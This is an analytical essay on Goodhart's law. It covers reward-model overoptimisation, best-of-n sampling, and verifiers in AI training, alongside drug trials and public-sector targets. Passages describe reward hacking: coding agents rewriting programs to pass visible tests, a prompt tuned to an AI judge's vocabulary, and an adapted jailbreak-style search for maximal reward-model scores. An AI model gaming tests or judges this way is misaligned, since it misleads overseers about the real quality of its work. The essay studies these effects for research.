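Language models are too complicated for anyone to see exactly when pushing a metric further starts to damage the goal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* examines much smaller problems, such as finding a way across a grid or choosing branches in a tree. The goal in each problem was a random reward, and the metrics blended it with a second random reward so that some were closer to the goal than others. Optimisation pressure was how strictly the agent followed the metric, from acting at random to acting perfectly by that metric. Performance on the goal fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 data points.

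That figure depends on how the experimenters sampled the rewards, so it does not estimate how often falls occur in real systems. It also counts falls of any size and does not distinguish losing some earlier gains from ending up worse off than at the start. But it shows that a fall is neither rare nor inevitable, even in problems where the metric contains no noise.

The explanation is geometric. One can describe a system's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible behaviours fill a solid with flat faces, like a cut gemstone. Expected reward is a sum of the coordinates with fixed weights, so the goal rises steadily in one direction and the metric in another.

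In a two-dimensional example, the metric is y + x/2 and the goal is y − x/2. The directions in which they rise fastest are about 53 degrees apart. The agent starts at x = 0 and y = 0, and cannot exceed x = 2 or y = 1.

| Position | x | y | Metric | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the wall at y = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Reaches the corner | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In open space the agent moves in the direction that raises the metric fastest, and this also raises the goal because the angle is less than 90 degrees. At the wall, y can go no higher, so the agent can raise the metric further only by moving along the wall towards larger x, which lowers the goal. In the table, the goal loses gains it had made. If x could go up to 3, the goal would finish at −0.5, which is net harm. The two cases have the same metric and goal and differ only in the length of the wall.

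Each time the agent reaches a new face of the feasible region, it has to turn, possibly away from the goal. Because the agent takes the steepest route first, the metric also rises more slowly per unit of movement after every turn. Slow, late gains in the metric are therefore the most likely to come with a loss on the goal, and the paper's stopping rule is based on this. The goal is less likely to fall when the angle between it and the metric is smaller.

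### Which curves are possible?

For best-of-n, one function contains everything that matters. Rank all the answers the model could give by their metric, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let g(u) be the average value of the goal at rank u. The best of n candidates has rank u with density n u^(n−1), so

expected goal = ∫ g(u) n u^(n−1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. As n grows, the weight moves towards the top of the ranking. Going from one candidate to two changes the expected goal by

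∫ g(u) (2u − 1) du

which is twice the covariance between the goal and the rank. A second candidate therefore helps exactly when the goal and the metric's ranking are positively correlated. With very large n, only the goal's value among the very top scorers counts. The overall correlation determines how the curve begins, and the top scorers determine how it ends.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a goal proportional to u¹²(1 − u). It improves up to about the 92nd percentile of the metric and then drops to zero at the top. The expected goal is proportional to n / ((n + 12)(n + 13)). On a scale where the best possible answer is worth 1, this gives:

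| Candidates (n) | Expected goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.68 |
| 80 | 0.32 |
| 156 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

The fall only reduces earlier gains until n = 156, after which it becomes net harm. Nothing unusual happens at that point, so someone who knew only the peak and the slope after it would not notice the change.

They also offer a general theorem that, for best-of-n and several related methods, the expected goal either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

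As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose the goal is 1 for answers in the bottom half of the metric's ranking and for those between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, and 0 for all others. The expected goal is then 0.60 with one candidate, 0.39 with three, 0.95 with fifty and 0.37 with a thousand, so it turns twice. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The conclusion holds if g itself turns at most once. That assumption is reasonable for a metric that works up to some point and misleads beyond it, but perhaps not for one with several separate flaws.

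The paper also tries to predict the curve's shape from the slope of g at the two ends of the ranking. The slope at the top predicts the end of the curve well, but the slope at the bottom is less reliable for the beginning, because at n = 1 every rank is equally likely. If g peaked at the 10th percentile and declined from there, the two slopes would predict a curve that rises and then falls, but adding a second candidate would already make the result worse.

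### Four shapes in practice

Khalaf and colleagues looked for these shapes in a real set of answers. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters had written 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. A reward model trained on human preferences stood in for the goal. The metrics came from small models, with 44 million parameters, trained on four amounts of data between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. Half were trained on clean labels and half on data with 25% label noise.

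In some runs, performance on the goal rose and then fell, more markedly when the labels were noisy or the data scarce. In others it fell from the first extra candidate, so the best choice was not to optimise at all. In a few it fell or stayed flat at low and moderate n, then improved at high n. The paper calls this "reward grokking", after grokking, in which a system suddenly improves during training after a long period without progress.

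The runs that fell from the start are good evidence of net harm. Under best-of-n, independent errors cannot push the goal below its starting level, so the errors in these runs must have depended on the goal. The paper does not count how many runs took each shape. It also suggests that with more training data the errors may just appear sooner, so the goal declines at once. Gao and colleagues found instead that more data consistently helped. The difference could come from the paper's tiny models or, with four training runs per condition, from chance.

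All this suggests that the rise and fall is not inevitable. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that optimising an imperfect score can produce curves of different shapes. If a metric equals the goal plus a constant, every score is wrong, but the answers are still ranked correctly, so best-of-n can never lower the expected value of the goal. Only errors that change which answers rank highest can lower it.

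The effect of errors in a score also depends on the optimisation method. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences between scores. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), errors that leave the ranking intact can still slow reinforcement learning, and some other errors can help it. A metric that gives everything nearly the same score gives the system very little to learn from, even if it ranks everything correctly.

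Changing the method can also remove the fall. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure the goal by win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats one from the original model. This starts at 50%, so anything lower is net harm. They prove that best-of-n does as well as any method can if n is well chosen and the metric usually ranks pairs of answers correctly, but too large an n can still do damage. They also add a penalty for answers that the original model would rarely give, and prove that this version's performance does not decay as n grows.

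### Tests and checkers

Much AI training now uses programs that check answers, such as unit tests for code or a comparison with the known solution to a mathematics problem. These programs are metrics too, although they look safer than a reward model's scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that checks only the final answer gives the same mark to a sound argument and a lucky guess.

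The simplest way to optimise against a checker is to keep trying until it accepts an answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) shows that, with unlimited attempts, accuracy approaches the checker's precision, the proportion of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 27% of all attempts are right and accepted, 7% are wrong and accepted, and the precision is 27/34, or 79%. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they cannot raise accuracy above 79%, so this is a weak Goodhart effect.

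As attempts increase, the mix of problems with accepted answers changes, which the plateau doesn't show. On easy problems, a correct answer usually passes early. If dozens of attempts have failed, the problem is probably hard for the model, and the answer that finally passes is more likely to be a mistake the checker missed. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that in mathematics, the proportion of false passes rose with the number of attempts needed, and that AI judges underestimated how common false passes were.

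Whether this does harm depends on how damaging a wrong answer is. Suppose a model faces 100 problems and gets 50 of them right half the time and the other 50 right 1% of the time. The checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. The last column subtracts one point for each wrong answer that passes, and problems with no accepted answer score zero.

| Attempts allowed | Problems with an accepted answer | Correct | Correct minus wrong |
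|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 26 | 22 |
| 4 | 58 | 47 | 36 |
| 10 | 73 | 51 | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 56 | 12 |

If wrong answers do no harm, the goal rises and levels off at 56. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the goal peaks at four attempts and ends below where it started. The model and the checker are the same in both cases. This may be why the best number of attempts is often small, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports from earlier work on code.

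Coding agents can optimise against tests by rewriting a program until it passes. *SpecBench* (2026) lets agents see tests that check each feature separately, then runs hidden tests that combine the features. For a database, the visible tests might check three commands one at a time, while the hidden tests use all three in one query. The gap between the two pass rates grows with the complexity of the task. But as with overfitting, a wider gap does not show whether the hidden pass rate rose, stayed flat or fell.

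Wahi describes a working system in which a change to the prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the system identified defects with the same precision as before. This is a weak Goodhart effect, although the evidence comes from a single change and not from a full curve measured at increasing levels of optimisation.

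### The results by outcome

None of the full curves in these studies uses fresh human judgements as the goal, so the labels below apply to the stand-ins.

| Study | Stand-in for the goal | Source of pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reward model, 6 billion parameters | Best-of-n, reinforcement learning | Loss of gains; net harm if the fitted curves continue |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | GPT-4's preferences | Training directly on comparisons | Loss of gains |
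| Aouad and colleagues | Reward model, 70 billion parameters | Best-of-n, reweighting of answers | Weak effect or loss of gains; the law covers only the peak |
| *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* | Random rewards | Following the metric more strictly | Loss of gains or net harm in 19.3% of cases; benign or weak in the rest |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Reward model trained on human preferences | Best-of-n | Loss of gains in some runs, net harm in others, sometimes with a late recovery |
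| *When Does Verification Pay Off?* | Correct answers | Retrying until a checker accepts | Weak effect |
| *Mining or Synthesis?* | Correct answers | More attempts per problem | Weak effect, or a strong one if wrong answers are costly |
| Wahi | Precision in identifying defects | One change to a prompt | Weak effect |
| *SpecBench* | Hidden tests | Rewriting code to pass visible tests | Undetermined from the gap alone |

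## What do medical trials and public targets show?

Medical researchers can seldom trace a whole curve as AI researchers do, but they can randomly assign patients to two groups, push a metric such as cholesterol further in one, and count heart attacks and deaths in both. Governments seldom randomise public targets, but a separate test or death records sometimes show what happened to the goal.

Doctors and economists rarely describe their results as weak or strong Goodhart effects, so those labels are mostly an interpretation of their figures.

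### Two points on the curve

A trial with two groups measures the goal at two levels of pushing the metric. If more patients die in the group where doctors pushed harder, the goal has fallen somewhere between those levels, which is a strong effect. The result is net harm if nobody pushed the metric in the comparison group. If doctors pushed it moderately there, the harder push may only have lost gains that the moderate push had made.

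A comparison that finds no difference is harder to interpret. Suppose a drug's benefit is 0 with no dose, 10 with half a dose and 0 with a full dose. A trial comparing the full dose with no dose would find no difference, and the drug would look useless.

The effects of public targets are also hard to isolate, because researchers often have to compare the years before a target with the years after it. If deaths rise, the target may be the cause, but the patients may also have become older or sicker.

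### Four drugs that raise HDL cholesterol

High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles carry cholesterol in the blood, and people with more HDL cholesterol tend to have less heart disease. People with more low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol tend to have more heart disease, and statins, which lower LDL, prevent heart attacks. Many researchers therefore hoped that raising HDL would prevent them too. *Illuminating HDL* (Rader, 2007) traces one method of raising HDL to the discovery that some people in Japan had extremely high levels because they lacked a working version of the protein CETP. Companies developed drugs to block this protein and tested four of them in large trials. HDL cholesterol was the metric, and the goal was fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths.

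Dalcetrapib raised HDL by 31–40%, compared with 4–11% on placebo, and hardly changed LDL. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* reports that the dalcetrapib trial ended early because the drug was not preventing heart disease. This looks like a weak Goodhart effect.

Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, gave 15,067 patients either torcetrapib and a statin or the statin alone. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72.1% and LDL had fallen by 24.9%, both apparent improvements. But the rate of major heart events was 25% higher than on the statin alone, and the death rate was 58% higher. The researchers stopped the trial early. Because the comparison group took no HDL drug, these results show that torcetrapib did net harm.

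Two more drugs raised HDL even further. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues (2017) found in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* that evacetrapib more than doubled it, yet 12.9% of patients taking the drug had a heart event, compared with 12.8% on placebo. Anacetrapib also doubled HDL, but Bowman, Hopewell and colleagues found in *Effects of Anacetrapib in Patients with Atherosclerotic Vascular Disease* that fewer patients taking it had major coronary events over about four years (10.8%, compared with 11.8% on placebo), with no significant difference in deaths.

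In the table, a ratio above 1 means more heart events on the drug than in the comparison group. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios that fit the data. Each trial defined heart events slightly differently.

| Drug | Rise in HDL | Fall in LDL | Ratio of heart events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalcetrapib | 31–40% | Almost none | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) |
| Torcetrapib | 72% | 25% | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) |
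| Anacetrapib | 104% | 17% or 41%, depending on the test | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |
| Evacetrapib | 133% | 31% | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |

The rows show four different ways of raising HDL, and each drug also had other effects on the body. The results therefore can't be read as one curve in which raising HDL does nothing at first, then does harm, then helps, then does nothing again.

### Why the route matters

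It helps to split the effect of a treatment into two parts:

change in goal = c × (change in metric) + s

Here c is how much the goal changes when the metric itself changes, and s is the effect of everything else the treatment does. A correlation among untreated people doesn't measure c, because something like exercise might raise HDL and separately protect the heart. In *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (2012), Voight and colleagues found that people who inherit a gene variant that raises HDL have no fewer heart attacks than others. This suggests that c is close to zero, at least for that way of raising HDL. If so, the result of raising HDL depends almost entirely on s, so a drug that does little else wastes effort and one with a harmful side effect does damage.

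For anacetrapib, s was probably the fall in LDL and similar particles. The cardiovascular researcher Kausik Ray, interviewed in Patrick Campbell's *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (2026), gives a rule of thumb that lowering LDL by 38 mg/dL cuts risk by 22%. Anacetrapib lowered non-HDL cholesterol, which includes LDL, by 17 mg/dL. If the same rule applies, risk should fall by

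1 − 0.78^(17/38) ≈ 10%

The trial found a 9% fall, so the doubling of HDL need not explain any of it. Landray and Bowman (2017) make a similar comparison in *REVEAL* by plotting the trial's result beside those of statin trials.

This makes evacetrapib puzzling, since it appeared to lower LDL by almost a third. The LDL measurement may have been misleading. Evacetrapib lowered apolipoprotein B, a protein carried by LDL and related particles, by only 15.5%. Landray and Bowman report that anacetrapib lowered LDL by 41% when measured by one laboratory method and 17% when measured by another. The length of treatment may also have mattered, since patients took evacetrapib for a median of 26 months and anacetrapib's benefit seemed to be larger in the later years of treatment.

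### What made torcetrapib harmful?

Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Rader attributes these changes to the torcetrapib molecule and not to blocking CETP, because other drugs that block CETP do not raise blood pressure in the same way. Deaths from heart disease were more common among patients with larger changes in their blood salts, which fits this explanation.

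But blood pressure alone doesn't explain the deaths. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients whose blood pressure rose more were less likely to die than those whose blood pressure rose less. Deaths from causes other than heart disease also doubled, including 24 from cancer against 14, and 9 from infection against none. Rader found these deaths much harder to explain.

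The other possible cause is the way the drug raised HDL. CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles, which the liver then takes up. Blocking CETP might therefore raise HDL cholesterol partly by keeping cholesterol from leaving HDL. If clearing cholesterol is what protects the heart, the metric could rise because clearance had slowed.

Barter and colleagues could not rule this out in 2007. The later trials make it a less likely cause of the deaths, because evacetrapib and anacetrapib block the same protein and raised HDL further without increasing mortality. In *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* (2025), Brody, Sitlani and colleagues looked for other causes among blood proteins that changed during treatment. For four of these proteins, genetic data suggested that the change would raise blood pressure. The result for one of the four is hard to interpret,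 because sildenafil blocks that protein and lowers blood pressure.

*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects don't explain the failure. It calculates that the rise in HDL should have cut deaths by 75% and the fall in LDL by another 25%, so a side effect would have had to cancel all of that and raise deaths by a further 25%, which seems very unlikely. But this calculation assumes that c is large. If raising HDL does nothing, a side effect has far less to cancel. The argument is therefore better evidence against the HDL theory than against side effects as the cause of harm.

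Rader notes that, among people taking torcetrapib, those whose HDL rose more had fewer heart events. A doctor who looked only at these patients might reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that the drug was working. Patients who respond well to a drug may simply be healthier, or better at taking their pills. A positive correlation among treated patients is therefore not evidence that pushing the metric further would help, although it can be when a committee only selects.

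### A cause that did not respond

A metric can fail as a target even when there is good evidence that it causes the disease. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is an LDL-like particle whose level depends largely on genes, and genetic studies have long suggested that it causes heart disease. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reported that the drug pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78% in a trial of more than 8,300 adults with cardiovascular disease. The drug did not change the time to a heart attack, stroke, urgent artery procedure or cardiovascular death.

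Ray still thinks Lp(a) is a cause. In the interview, he suggests that the drug may have come too late for these patients, or that a benefit may require longer treatment or even higher starting levels. He also suggests that it may work mainly when other risks are uncontrolled, and doctors had already treated most of these patients' other risks. All of these explanations are possible, and the trial doesn't show which is right. For now, the evidence shows a weak effect in people who already have heart disease, and we can infer little from it about people who don't.

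### Lower blood sugar and more deaths

In the ACCORD trial, doctors tried to lower an established metric, HbA1c, further than usual. HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, and it reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. Among people with diabetes, those with higher HbA1c have more complications. The trial assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes to either an intensive target below 6.0% or a standard target of 7.0–7.9%. The intensive group reached 6.4% and the standard group 7.5%.

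Over about three and a half years, 257 people died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, or roughly one extra death for every 95 patients treated intensively. The hazard ratio was 1.22, with a 95% interval from 1.01 to 1.46, so the true increase in the death rate could have been anywhere from 1% to 46%. The researchers ended intensive treatment early.

This is a strong effect if judged by deaths. It looks more like a weak one on the trial's main outcome, which combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, with 352 cases against 371 in the standard group. Non-fatal heart attacks became less common. The trial also can't show whether intensive treatment was worse than no treatment or only lost some of the gains from standard treatment, because doctors were lowering blood sugar in both groups. Untreated patients might have done worse than either group.

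The harm partly faded after the survivors returned to ordinary care. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) found that the two groups no longer differed in deaths from all causes, but cardiovascular deaths were still 20% higher in the group that had received intensive treatment.

### The dispute over the cause

Low blood sugar, or hypoglycaemia, was an obvious possible cause of the deaths because it can lead to dangerous heart rhythms, seizures and coma. *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* reports that 10.5% of patients under intensive treatment needed medical help for it, compared with 3.5% under standard treatment. The review adds that these episodes might have killed patients or might only have been a sign that they were already frail.

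Later evidence has not settled this. *Severe hypoglycaemia and absolute risk of cause-specific mortality* notes that severe episodes were associated with a higher risk of death in both ACCORD groups, and that some later studies have confirmed the theory while others have refuted it. *Cardiac implications of hypoglycaemia in patients with diabetes* calls the theory plausible but notes that the ACCORD investigators could not establish the cause. A more recent review, *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, lists other predictors of death in the trial, including high HbA1c at the start and nerve damage. Randomisation should have balanced these between the groups, so they can explain the extra deaths only if intensive treatment was more dangerous for patients who had them.

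Two other trials, ADVANCE and VADT, make a simple explanation harder. The figures below come from *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*, which compares both trials with ACCORD.

| Trial | Patients | HbA1c at the start | HbA1c at the end, intensive group | Deaths compared with standard treatment | Severe hypoglycaemia, intensive group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | 10,251 | 8.1% | 6.4% | 22% more | 16.2% |
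| ADVANCE | 11,140 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 7% fewer, not significant | 2.7% |
| VADT | 1,791 | 9.5% | 6.9% | 6.5% more, not significant | 21.1% |

ADVANCE reached the same HbA1c as ACCORD without extra deaths, so an HbA1c of 6.4% is probably not deadly in itself. Its patients started closer to that level and had far fewer episodes of severe hypoglycaemia, which fits the hypoglycaemia theory. VADT fits the theory less well, because severe episodes were more common than in ACCORD but deaths did not clearly increase. But VADT was small, and its result is also compatible with an increase in deaths as large as ACCORD's.

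In a 2010 analysis of the ACCORD data, Riddle and colleagues found that patients in the intensive group were more likely to die if their average HbA1c during treatment was higher. The extra risk from intensive treatment appeared only among those who averaged above 7%. As with torcetrapib, treated patients with better metrics had better outcomes, although the treatment as a whole did harm. The harm may have come from intensively treating people whose blood sugar would not come down, but this is only a plausible guess, because nobody had randomised patients by how well they responded.

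The earlier UKPDS trial found that strict control reduced damage to small blood vessels, but its results can't simply be joined with ACCORD's to draw a curve that rises and then falls. The trials differed in their patients as well as in how strict the control was. UKPDS patients had only just developed diabetes, while ACCORD patients had lived with it for about ten years.

### Test scores in Kentucky

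Schools rarely have an outcome measure as clear as the number of deaths. Researchers can instead compare scores on the test that carries rewards and penalties with scores on an audit test, which covers similar material but has no consequences for the school. If pupils have learned more, both scores should rise.

In the early 1990s, Kentucky began rewarding and penalising schools based on a new state test. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Koretz and Barron compared it with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to samples of pupils. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a very large gain for two years, but scores on the national test did not rise. In mathematics, state scores rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations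 between 1992 and 1996, and the gain on the national test was about a quarter as large.

Measured learning was flat in reading, which looks like a weak effect. In mathematics the state's test scores became inflated, but learning still rose. The state's scheme may have added little to that rise, because pupils elsewhere in the country were making similar gains on the national test. The comparison also depends on the two tests covering much the same skills, and some of the missing gain could be real learning that the national test did not measure.

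*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, presented by Koretz, Linn and colleagues in 1991, shows how specific to one test such gains can be. It examined a school district that had replaced one commercial mathematics test with another. Third-grade scores dropped by about half a school year in the first year, then recovered over the next few years as teachers got used to the new test. When the researchers gave the old test again, pupils scored about half a year lower than pupils had when that test still counted. Pupils had become better at the new test and worse at the old one, so the rise in scores after the switch did not mean they had become half a year better at mathematics.

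The extra test preparation may displace teaching in other subjects. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), the economist Brian Jacob found that scores on Chicago's high-stakes test rose sharply after the city introduced penalties, but younger pupils did no better on a low-stakes state exam. Teachers also shifted effort away from science and social studies, which did not count. This kind of trade-off can turn a weak effect into a strong one, though the total effect depends on how much each subject is worth.

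Pressure on scores can also produce real learning. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) compared states that first faced test-based penalties under the 2002 federal law with states that already had similar schemes. By 2007, the law appeared to have raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on the low-stakes national test by about 0.23 standard deviations, but it had no visible effect on fourth-grade reading. The comparison helps rule out national trends, but it measures only the effect of introducing penalties. Schools that already faced heavy pressure might respond differently to more.

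### England's four-hour target

In the early 2000s, the English health service told hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge almost every emergency patient within four hours. Critics soon reported gaming. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes patients kept waiting in ambulances outside because the four hours began only when they came through the door.

The target still seems to have saved lives. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye studied it using the large number of patients who left emergency departments just before the four hours were up. They estimated how long people would have waited without the target by extrapolating from the smooth pattern of waits further from the deadline. They then compared the deaths predicted by this pattern with actual deaths. The target cut waits by about 20 minutes for the patients it affected and lowered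 their mortality by about 14%. It also led doctors to admit some people to hospital whom they would otherwise have sent home.

The metric distorted medical decisions, but the goal still improved, so there was neither a weak nor a strong effect over this range. This is probably because long waits are themselves dangerous. Gruber and colleagues compared patients of different severity and departments with different levels of crowding, and concluded that the shorter waits were more likely than the extra admissions to have saved lives.

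The estimate assumes that the target did not change waits far from the four-hour mark. If staff hurried everyone, or neglected people who had already missed the deadline, the pattern extrapolated from those waits would be wrong. The study also compares a four-hour target only with no target, so it doesn't show whether a two-hour target would save more lives or leave doctors too little time to diagnose patients.

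### Readmission penalties in the United States

The evidence on readmissions is more divided. A patient who has to return to hospital within 30 days may have received poor care the first time. In 2010, Congress passed a law to penalise hospitals with too many readmissions among older patients in the public Medicare programme, starting in October 2012 with heart failure, heart attacks and pneumonia. A hospital can reduce its readmissions by caring for patients better or by turning away people who need to come back.

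Some researchers found that deaths rose as readmissions fell. Ankur Gupta and colleagues (2018) studied about 115,000 heart failure patients from before and after the law. The 30-day readmission rate fell from 20.0% to 18.4%, while the 30-day death rate rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. This would be a strong Goodhart effect if the penalties caused the rise in deaths, but the study had no comparison group of hospitals exempt from the penalties, so it could not show what would have happened without them.

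Wadhera and colleagues (2018) used a much larger set of about eight million hospital stays and allowed for earlier trends. After the law passed, deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose faster than before among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but not among those with heart attacks. The increase was mainly among patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning sick people away. However, total deaths within 45 days of admission did not increase significantly for any of the three conditions. Some patients may have died at home or in a hospice instead of in hospital, which would raise deaths after discharge without raising the total.

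Khera and colleagues (2018) examined similar Medicare records month by month and also found that deaths after discharge had risen for heart failure and pneumonia. But the rise had begun before Congress passed the law, and its pace did not change then or when the penalties began. On this reading, the penalties did not cause the rise.

*Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) instead compared hospitals that expected large penalties with those that expected small ones. A national trend in deaths would affect both groups, so it should not distort the comparison much. The hospitals that expected large penalties reduced readmissions more, and their patients' mortality also fell slightly. Better care explained roughly half of the drop in readmissions. The rest came from changes in which returning patients the hospitals admitted, so some of the drop was gaming.

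This comparison is more convincing than the before-and-after figures, and it makes a large overall increase in deaths unlikely. But an average across conditions could hide extra deaths in a particular group, such as people with severe heart failure. The law also capped the penalties, eventually at 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments for inpatient care, and hospitals might have turned away many more people if they had stood to lose a third of their income.

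## How can one tell which case one is in?

The medical researchers knew which drugs had done harm because they had counted heart attacks and deaths in both groups. People who push a metric usually have no such measure of the goal. They can see the metric go up as they push harder, but it goes up whether the goal is rising, flat or falling.

### What one can learn from the scores alone

How fast the metric rises gives some information about which case one is in. The table gives the score a candidate needs to survive selection in the earlier example, where the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are normal, exponential or power-law.

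| Candidates kept | Score needed, normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1.09 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.19 | 1.46 | 1.65 |
| Top 0.01% | 1.27 | 1.69 | 2.73 |
| Top 0.0001% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 10.5 |

With exponential errors, the cutoff score rises by 0.23 each time selection becomes ten times stricter. With normal errors the steps shrink, and with power-law errors they grow. Widening gaps between the top scores are therefore a sign of a heavy tail, but the sign appears late. At the top 1%, the exponential and power-law columns are still almost the same, although the expected goal under power-law errors has already fallen from 0.92 to 0.85.

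A quantile plot makes this kind of comparison for a whole sample. It plots each score against the value that a reference distribution, such as the normal, would have at the same rank. If the scores follow the reference distribution, the points form a straight line. If the points bend upwards at the top end, the scores' upper tail is heavier than the reference distribution's.

The Hill estimator reduces the tail to a number. Sort the scores from highest to lowest as M₁, M₂ and so on, and choose how many top scores, k, to use. Then

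H = (1/k) Σ ln( Mᵢ / Mₖ₊₁ )

where the sum runs over the top k scores. Some papers report 1/H instead. For the power law in which each doubling makes a value eight times rarer, H is about 0.33 however few top scores one uses. For a standard normal distribution, H is about 0.29 for the top 10%, 0.13 for the top 1% and 0.08 for the top 0.1%, and it keeps falling towards zero. Researchers therefore calculate H for many values of k and check whether it settles. A single reading from the top 10% could hardly tell these two distributions apart. The choice of k varies in practice: *Attention Kernels for Learning Maps Between Heavy-Tailed Measures* (2026) uses the top 10% of 16,384 points in one setting and the top 1% of 65,536 in another.

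Daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, are a standard example of heavy-tailed data. *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) reports a 1/H of 2.52 for them, which would make a return about six times rarer with each doubling in size. It also notes that the estimator assumes a power law and does not establish that there is one. H also depends on where zero lies, which is often arbitrary for a reward model's scores. Adding 10 to every score changes all the ratios between scores but not their ranking.

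### The tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues used both tools on two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They also had a language model write 16,000 shorter texts and scored those with Starling.

The smaller model's scores on random strings looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores on the written texts. Starling's scores on random strings were harder to interpret, because the quantile plots showed a tail heavier than normal, with one outlier, and H was about 0.20 over part of its range but unstable elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the written texts because deployed language models don't write at random.

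A sample of 16,000 contains almost no information about one-in-a-million scores, so they also searched for extreme scores directly. They adapted a method other researchers had built to find inputs that break a model's safety training, and used it to change tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best text it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The language model was very unlikely to write this text. Training it to do so just 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Keeping only the top-scoring one in 630,000 ordinary texts would give the same divergence and raise the average far more. If the tail had been very heavy, a model could have gained a huge average score from rare extreme texts with almost no divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts,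 though, so it cannot rule such texts out.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, found a similar result with a newer reward model. They collected 5,000 scores for each of two partly written answers to competition mathematics problems. The top 20% of scores closely followed the tail of a normal distribution, even where the rest did not. They saw the same pattern in nine more cases. But 5,000 scores per case are too few to show how scores rarer than about one in 5,000 are distributed.

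Such measurements easily go wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) estimated the tail of the scores from a program that rates how toxic a text is. It used an index that is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a power law. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The pilot had passed a standard test of fit, even though it had only 100 scores in the top 5%.

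The high readings were also misleading, because the program's ratings are probabilities, which cannot exceed 1 and so cluster just below it. On a scale without that ceiling, the index fell to between 0 and −0.18, which means a light tail. Later, a comparison between two language models looked significant at only one of five cut-offs, so anyone who had tested only that one would have published a false result.

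### Why light tails are not enough

All these researchers measured the tail of the metric, but the theorems concern the tail of the discrepancy. If the discrepancy is independent of the goal, a light-tailed metric means a light-tailed discrepancy, because if the discrepancy had a heavy upper tail, nothing would offset the large errors and the metric would have a heavy upper tail too.

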